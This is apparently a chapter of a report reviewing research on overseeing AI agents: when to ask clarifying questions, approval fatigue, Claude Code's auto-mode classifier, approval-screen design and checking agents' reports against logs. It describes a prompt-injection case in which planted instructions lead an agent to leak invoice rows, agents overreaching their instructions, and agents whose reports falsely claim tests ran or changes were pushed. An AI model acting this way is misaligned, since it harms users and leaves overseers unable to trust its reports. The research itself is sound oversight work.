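Small risks at each step add up over a long task, so an agent's confidence in its current step is a poor guide to the outcome. This limits how well an agent can decide when to ask by stating its confidence at every step and stopping when it drops. Confidence is *calibrated* if the agent succeeds in about 80% of the cases where it says 80%.

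*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the agent's prediction target as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that one failed step can ruin a task however confident the agent was about the others. For ReAct, a common agent design, it reports that the average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 31 percentage points when confidence was taken from the last step, and 26 points when it was taken from the least confident step. Neither measure is accurate enough for deciding whether to interrupt somebody.

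Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested how early in a task an agent's confidence predicts whether it will succeed. Five open-weight models worked on 646 hard research questions, with eight attempts at each, and stated their confidence at every step. The researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen successful run had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, which would be 50% if confidence were uninformative. Halfway through the task, the figure was no higher than 60% for any of the signals they tested. It was still below 70% nine-tenths of the way through, and reached 85% at the end.

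The likely reason is that agents change direction, so doubt about a path they soon abandon is a poor guide to where they will end up. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then jumped to 85% when a new combination of search terms led to the right man. On the hardest set of web questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of direction.

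Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final answer and starting again if confidence is low. That works for a research question, but the joinery can't restart an order after the supplier has cut the boards. An agent's confidence that it can finish a task also differs from its confidence that it understood the request. It could be correctly 98% sure that it can place the oak order and still put the wrong thickness on the form. For office work, a concrete trigger, such as two conflicting documents, is probably a better reason to ask than a drop in confidence.

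### What training rewards

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues argue that common benchmarks encourage guessing, because an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that asks. Training can encourage guessing too. Suppose a guess is right 40% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correctly finished task and 0 otherwise, and nobody is there to answer questions. Guessing then earns 0.4 on average and stopping to ask earns nothing, so training will favour guessing.

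The same team trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on Ask-F1. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. Developers can therefore teach an agent when to ask, but the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary training caused the reluctance to ask, because the team didn't train a comparison model rewarded only for finishing tasks. The differences between harnesses suggest that product instructions cause some of the reluctance.

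### How often Claude Code asks in practice

Benchmarks contain gaps that researchers put there on purpose, whereas Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at ordinary use, including 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

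Users who had done around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. More experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, but they also let the agent run without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Experienced users seem to approve fewer individual actions and step in more when something goes wrong.

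The reasons for stopping are more informative than the rates:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
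| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied something the agent lacked or had got wrong. In some of these cases, it probably should have asked first. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study can't settle whether Claude asks at the right moments, because Claude assigned the labels and nobody recorded whether each question was needed. The figures on questions and interruptions also come from a single product, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Its users mostly do programming work and can test their results more easily than Ines can test an order.

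### When to ask

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of timing by taking the decision away from the agent. They gave it the missing information at a fixed point in the task, in over 6,000 runs. On the tool-use tasks, the share solved in at least one of three attempts was:

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
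|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal bases all its work on the mistake, so three-quarters of the benefit of clarifying the goal is gone by the time the agent is 30% of the way through. Some of the groups in the study were small. According to the paper's summary, any answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but its figures for programming tasks with missing constraints contradict this. In those tasks, agents that got an answer 90% of the way through still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% without one.

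In separate sessions where agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but asking at the very start wouldn't solve the problem, because Opus 4.6 found few blockers from the description alone. A sensible order would be for the agent to settle the goal, look through the files without changing anything, and then ask about whatever conflicts or is missing before doing work that depends on it.

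### What an interruption costs

These figures measure only the effect on the task. Gulati and colleagues cite two older studies of people, one showing that the effect of an interruption depends on its timing (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) and one measuring the burden of recovering from it (Mark and colleagues, 2008). In the benchmarks, the user is a program that answers immediately and has no other work for a question to interrupt.

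Pu and colleagues came closest to accounting for the time that questions take from the user, by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy its user was. When they described a supervisor sitting and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its average score for completed parts of the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 questions it dropped had added about half as much to the score, on average, as those it kept. Whether dropping them was right depends on how much the executive's time is worth, which the experiment didn't measure. A firm could estimate this by timing how long its staff take to answer a question and return to their work.

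### How to word the question

Listed options are quick to answer on a phone, and they reveal what the agent has assumed. But if the customer has switched from oak to ash and the agent offers only 27 mm and 32 mm oak, Ines may pick one without noticing that the wood is wrong, so the list needs a way to reject every option. An open question is better when the agent can't guess the range of answers, for example when it needs to know what a report is for.

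An agent can ask several questions in one interruption if the person can answer each separately. Pu and colleagues found that the most common flaw was the compound question, which joins two or more points in one sentence. If the agent asks "Is 27 mm right, and should it go to the workshop?", a reply of "yes" is clear, but "no" could reject either point or both. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in programming, found that extra questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because they add irrelevant or unusable information to the model's context. *CONTRA* (2026), which tests a method for selecting questions, includes 80 tasks with no missing information in order to count needless questions as well as useful ones.

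The agent should also choose a question this person can answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Ines should decide what the customer gets, and the agent can work out how to fill in the supplier's form.

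For smaller points, the agent can state a default that will apply if nobody answers. This saves the person a reply and still gives them a chance to object. It suits choices that are easy to reverse, such as a delivery address that the supplier will change on request. If the action is irreversible, the default should be to wait.

For the Carrow staircase, a vague version of the question would be "Could you clarify the requirements for the timber order?" Ines reads it on her phone between two customers. She can't tell which requirement is unclear, and the easiest reply, "same as last time", leaves the agent guessing. A better message would be:

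> How thick should the oak treads be for the Carrow staircase? They're 32 mm in the drawing (3 March) but 27 mm in the quote the customer signed (10 March). You can reply "32", "27" or "something else". The supplier needs the order by 3 pm for Friday delivery and won't take cut boards back. If I don't hear from you by then, I won't order, and delivery will move to Tuesday.

The longer message leaves Ines with less to do. The dates may remind her that the customer chose thinner treads after seeing the drawing. She can tell from the deadline whether the question can wait until her next customer has gone, and if she misses it, the firm loses a few days but no timber. When she replies "27", the agent should show her the finished order with that figure before sending it, so she can see that it used her answer. If she doesn't know which document is right, she can forward the message to Tom without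 adding anything.

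## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

Whether it is useful to have Ines approve a payment depends on how often she would notice a wrong one. In the earlier example, a £2 interruption to prevent a possible £500 loss was worthwhile only if she caught at least 20% of errors. In a 2026 experiment, more than a thousand paid testers fell short of that rate, even though the command they had to catch was obviously dangerous.

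### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

For the experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one *permission prompt* (the approval request that appears before the agent runs a command) showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no harm.

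The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Claude Code's auto mode, its automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. If a person as attentive as these testers had reviewed everything that auto mode let through, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

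Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who click fastest may also reach 50 prompts soonest. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work.

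It is unclear how far the 13.6% applies outside this setting. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted, and someone who assumed the environment was disposable could reasonably have pressed Allow. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this study, which matters because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command.

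Anthropic sells the product that performed better, but some outside observers find the result plausible. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click OK every few steps won't keep them safe. He also notes that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, since most prompts are probably for routine commands. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99.9%.

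The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But they have more reasons to reject a plan. They may dislike the approach or want to add a step, without having spotted a danger.

Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

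Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, an action the user hadn't explicitly requested caused harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

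These percentages don't show how common such harm is overall, because they cover only flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily, that group could include more harmless sessions, which would lower its rate. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but weaker evidence.

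People who review an agent's code carefully don't seem much less likely to approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance.

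Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be explained only by heavier users seeing more incidents and more prompts.

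### Warnings before agents

Security researchers encountered this problem long before there were AI agents to supervise. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises three of the main findings. Böhme and Köpsell showed in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when they look like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few phone users noticed or understood the permissions screen shown when they installed an app. Akhawe and Felt showed in 2013 that the effect of a browser warning depends strongly on its design.

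The 2013 finding shows that people don't ignore every warning. Repetition reduces attention, an effect psychologists call *habituation*, but some warnings work much better than others. Coding agents add another difficulty because they make up commands as they work, so the user has to judge both what a command does and whether it belongs to the task. Phone apps, by contrast, ask everyone for much the same permissions, such as access to the camera or contacts list.

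### How auto mode decides, and when it asks

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature in March as a research preview. In August the company made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version in which it is the starting mode on every plan. Auto mode is part of the harness. As Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains, it handles each tool call in a fixed order:

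1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in its working folder.
3. It sends everything else to a *classifier*, a model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for another way to do the job.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions that the first has flagged. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something.

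On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, the two stages together missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A developer who types "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

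*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an outside test, found the same weakness. Claude Code's checker missed 67% of 24 actions that the user had not authorised, but 8% when the researchers added a statement of what the user had authorised. The same change reduced the share missed by the checker in OpenAI's Codex from 92% to between 20% and 26%. The 89% catch rate therefore applies to commands that look dangerous in themselves. Automated reviewers do much worse when an action is wrong only because nobody asked for it, unless they have a clear statement of the limits.

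Claude Code's auto mode pauses after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then goes back to asking the person for approval, and approving the pending action turns auto mode back on. If nobody is there to answer, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work.

The classifier also applies limits that a user types into the chat, such as "wait until I review before deploying". But it reads them from the conversation each time, so compacting the conversation can remove them, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic advises users to write a rule that forbids the action.

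### Setting the rules in advance

If people judge badly when a prompt interrupts them, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 by having 113 people with no professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and tidying up. Eleven of its 18 actions belonged to the tasks they had given it, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

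One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had already allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to each person. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Set standing rules |
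|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer, though that difference was no longer statistically significant after a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

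The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision until the agent made a request. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked.

Yan describes this as a gap between a preference and a commitment. Someone can prefer that an assistant never read their private messages, but the preference protects them only if they turn it into a rule that decides cases they haven't seen yet. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle a set of examples. Under the "ask" rules, they later had to decide on 56 overreach actions that matched an example they had answered with "never", and they approved 24. These approvals broke no rule, because "ask" had left the decision to them.

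Participants had some reason to choose "ask" over "never". A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass, and the "never" rules did stop 11 actions that people needed. But this doesn't fully explain the choice. Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so a ban would have blocked nothing people needed, yet 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask", though they couldn't have known that in advance. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until a specific and plausible request is on the screen, even though it looks like the cautious middle option.

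Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. Ines couldn't forbid all payments, but she could forbid payments to any account that Marek hasn't confirmed. Yan suggests that a system could propose such rules itself. For example, if a user always approves messages to the same person, it could offer to allow them in future. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and not a stable preference. A system that learned from Ines's hurried clicks could offer to always allow actions she had approved carelessly.

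The experiment compared three whole designs, so it can't show why people with standing rules approved more when asked. Yan also recruited some of that group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger among the original participants. The experiment involved no real money or messages. Overreach also isn't always unwelcome. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, this group blocked 68% of overreach.

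### Why catch rates differ so much

People refused 13.6% of the bad actions in Anthropic's experiment and 59.6% in Yan's. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests and approved 92% of the harmless ones, so they weren't simply guessing. Volunteers did better with redesigned screens.

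| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions refused | 13.6% | 45% | 59.6% |
| How common bad actions were | One per session | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Earlier requests in the session | Sometimes more than 50 | At most 11, after two for practice | At most 17 |
| What the person read | A command | A short description | A plain sentence |

All three conditions were least favourable in Anthropic's experiment. No study varied all three, so how much each contributes is unknown, but there are reasons to think all of them matter.

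The rarity of dangerous actions matters because people stop looking for things they rarely find. Bainbridge made this point about operators who watch a process in which almost nothing happens. In principle, an automated reviewer could help by sending people only the suspicious actions. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. If Ines reviews them all, one in 1,000 of the actions she sees is dangerous. If she reviews only those that a classifier with Anthropic's published error rates would block, she sees about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about one in six is dangerous.

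Results from Yan's second group suggest this may not be enough. The model sent these people all seven overreach actions for approval, so 70% of the requests they saw were for something they hadn't asked for, compared with 39% in the group that reviewed everything. They still blocked slightly less than that group. They knew the assistant would ask when it was unsure, but its requests used the same neutral wording the other groups saw and didn't explain the doubt, which left people without a reason to refuse.

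The number of earlier requests seems to matter less. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals fell by 12 points over a session, which is too little on its own to explain the differences between studies. What the person reads can make a bigger difference. When Hossain and colleagues changed only the screen, keeping the number and mix of requests the same, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 45% with the conventional prompt to 76% with the most effective design.

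People will probably catch a smaller share of bad requests at work than in a test where half the requests are bad. A firm that wants to know what share its own staff catch has to measure it, for instance by planting test cases among real requests.

### Requests that nobody could judge

Sometimes an attentive person can't catch a dangerous action because the approval prompt doesn't reveal it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. They traced each one to the model, the harness, the user's review or a combination of these. The user's review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do.

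In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a string of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. It also included an option to stop asking about that editing command, which would have allowed later edits to other files without approval. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the person who approves it agrees to run whatever the script contains without seeing it in the prompt.

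Such prompts and approval fatigue reinforce each other. People have little reason to keep looking closely at requests if doing so rarely tells them anything. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly which lines of a file have changed, were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. This may be because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs. But a diff also gives the reviewer something definite to check, which a line of shell code often doesn't.

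In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, the user permanently lost at least some data or secrets because of the agent's mistake. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a damaged scratch file, so these percentages don't apply to all accidents, and they don't show how often accidents happen.

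### Approving plans and boundaries instead

These results support asking people to make fewer, larger decisions, such as whether to approve a plan or where to set a boundary. People review a plan once, and it describes in plain language what the agent is trying to achieve. A boundary limits what the agent can reach. The most common kind is a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where the agent can use only certain files and network connections. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Willison also prefers boundaries, and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

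A third option is to let the agent work and have the user check the result before it takes effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They gave agents 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. With this system, the user judges changes to files, which are easier to understand than commands.

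Each of these has gaps. Approving a plan doesn't stop the agent from doing more than the plan describes, as the Magentic-UI team found. Sandboxes often block legitimate work or contain valuable files that the agent can still damage, and these problems played a part in 41 of the 290 reports. Some users switch the sandbox off when an agent keeps asking to run a command outside it. A review at the end can also become a habit, and it comes too late to undo some actions, such as sending a secret to someone else.

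For this reason, even people who want fewer prompts usually keep some. Chen and colleagues argue that designers should decide separately how to oversee payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to outsiders, and that high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

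Claude Code users can keep such a checkpoint by adding an "ask" rule, which asks for approval even in auto mode. The rule has to match the action reliably, though. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, misses the same command when an option comes between `git` and `push`. A dedicated payment tool avoids this problem because every payment has to go through it.

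A refusal also needs a clear scope. Salerno and colleagues recommend that users be able to reject either a single action or a whole approach. If Ines refuses a transfer because the account looks wrong, the agent shouldn't then try to pay the same invoice by card.

A person adds most when they can find out something that the agent and the classifier can't. If Hallam's new account had been fraudulent, nothing in Ines's instruction or the payment call would have shown it, but Marek could have found out by ringing the supplier. The joinery could therefore let its agent search, match and file without asking, have the harness block payments to unconfirmed accounts, and save the approval box for large or unusual payments. Ines might then see two requests a week instead of forty a day, although none of these experiments tested whether people catch more when they answer so few.

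## What should a request or report show the person who must judge it?

Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that checks suppliers' invoices against a firm's books. Its user has said that the firm's outside auditor may receive only the totals. An attacker has planted instructions in one supplier's note. The agent follows them and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

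The request looks acceptable because the user lets the agent send files and has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent put into the file several steps earlier, and the request shows neither that step nor the user's restriction. Opening the attachment would help here, but not if it contained only harmless-looking totals calculated from records the agent wasn't allowed to use. Hossain and colleagues call this kind of violation *cumulative*, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier events. A *local* violation, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, is visible in the request itself.

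### Showing the consequence of an action

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen around four principles:

1. Quote the user's original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Show the exact tool, file and recipient from a trusted record of the agent's tool calls, not from the agent's own description. Check again if any of these change after the review.
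3. State the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it. In the example, the screen says that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor.
4. Link that statement to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

The screen shows the rule and the action's effect together, and the reviewer judges whether the action breaks the rule.

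To state the effect, the software needs a record of each file's *lineage*, the data that went into it. When the agent writes a new file from several sources, the monitor treats the file as descended from all of them and from their own sources. If report.csv draws on a file of totals and a file of raw rows, the monitor counts the raw rows as part of its history even if the agent copied only the totals. This can cause false alarms, but it keeps sensitive data from dropping out of the record unnoticed.

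In a test with 120 forbidden and 120 harmless requests, the monitor flagged 107 of the forbidden ones, missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to decide on the other six. It also flagged five harmless requests. Without the lineage links, it caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69. It caught 51 when parts of the record were missing, so a firm whose tools don't log everything would get less protection.

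### Comparing four screens

The researchers then divided their 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different screen. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
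| Those details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log and the organised screen contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of arrangement. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the organised screen. After statistical adjustment, the organised screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Organising the evidence may have made no difference to safety, though it probably saved about five seconds per decision.

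The organised screen didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues think one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account. They also haven't tested whether people notice when the statement of the consequence is wrong. A reviewer who has learned to rely on that statement might check less.

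The fuller screens also led people to refuse slightly more harmless requests, 17 of 120 on the organised screen compared with 10 of 120 on the simplest one. The difference could be due to chance, but if real, it would matter to a firm. Suppose 2% of the joinery's payments are wrong, each wrong payment costs £500, and each wrongly refused payment incurs a £50 late fee. At the rates in the study, switching from the simplest screen to the organised one would prevent about £3.08 of losses per request and add about £2.86 in late fees. That leaves 22p to cover 17 more seconds of Ines's time. If a wrong payment cost £5,000 and the late fee stayed the same, the switch would clearly be worthwhile. Both refusal rates would probably change in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rarer and approval fatigue has time to set in.

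### Faster checking and false confidence

People also have to judge work that an agent has already finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al.) reports three studies of how people check answers from Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, one person believed an activity log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. When the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth price, it often estimated one, and only three of the six people affected noticed.

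The second study tested three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. The summaries covered different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the flowchart itself also seems to have misled people. Several explained that they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and a reasonable process can still contain a badly executed step.

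For the third study, the team added the checklist and assumptions to the original log and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong. The published averages imply these results:

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
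| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when a wrong answer got through, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the redesigned display. The two extra correct judgements came from people rejecting fewer correct answers. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is barely statistically significant.

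The checklist marked completed requirements with green ticks, and the researchers suspect that these raised people's confidence. One participant remarked that the system seemed "100% confident" because of the check mark. But the ticks relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met it. Better organisation can't correct a false statement in the record, and it may make that statement more convincing.

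### How experienced developers check agents' work

Many software developers put much of the effort of supervising agents into the plan. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on their own projects. The developers wrote down the goal, the limits and how they would recognise success, often over several rounds with the agent's help. Some then followed the agent's progress, while others planned the next task or watched YouTube.

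When the agent finished, the developers compared the result with what they had meant. One developer explained that a plan can't capture everything, so the agent fills some gaps by guessing. Those guesses become visible only in the result. This suggests that a report should list them, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist listed assumptions.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Most rarely watched an agent while it ran. They described four shortcuts for reviewing its work afterwards:

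- They treated the plan as a faithful proxy for what the agent had done.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Not everyone did this for every task. One developer read and approved every line of code, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how it worked. But agents produce a lot of code, and each correction can change parts the developer has already checked. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers, similarly found that professionals keep control through planning and supervision but don't always read the code.

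These shortcuts save time, but three of them rely on what the agent says. The plan is a useful proxy only if the agent follows it, a summary is worth skimming only if it is accurate, and a report that the tests passed is reassuring only if the agent ran them.

### Comparing the agent's report with the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what agents planned and reported in 5,851 real coding sessions with the harness's log of their tool calls. In the 2,646 sessions with both a usable plan and a log, agents abandoned 28% of the planned steps on average. Departing from the plan isn't necessarily bad, and developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had departed from its plan. But a developer who reads only the plan won't know which steps the agent abandoned.

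The final reports referred to about 9% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so most of the detail had to go. The more serious problem is that some of the claims had no support in the log:

| The agent's report | The log |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | The agent searched the text of the test files but never ran a test. |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | The agent edited files and checked their status, but never sent them. |
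| "Created PR #117." | The agent looked at test runs and files, but never created the proposed change. |

The study doesn't provide a reliable rate for such claims. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, but when they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%. Most of the model's errors favored the agent. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from its overall figure.

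They also tested whether reports match the plan more closely than the log. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of basic actions, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then measured the share of the report's sequence that appeared in the plan in the same order, and subtracted the share that appeared in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit. If its report mentions all three steps, the plan contains 100% of the report's steps and the log contains 67%, so the score is +33 points.

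This score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of that rise follows from the definitions, because when an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan and the score can't be above zero. The result is still a reason for caution, because a developer may take agreement between the plan and the report as confirmation that the work happened.

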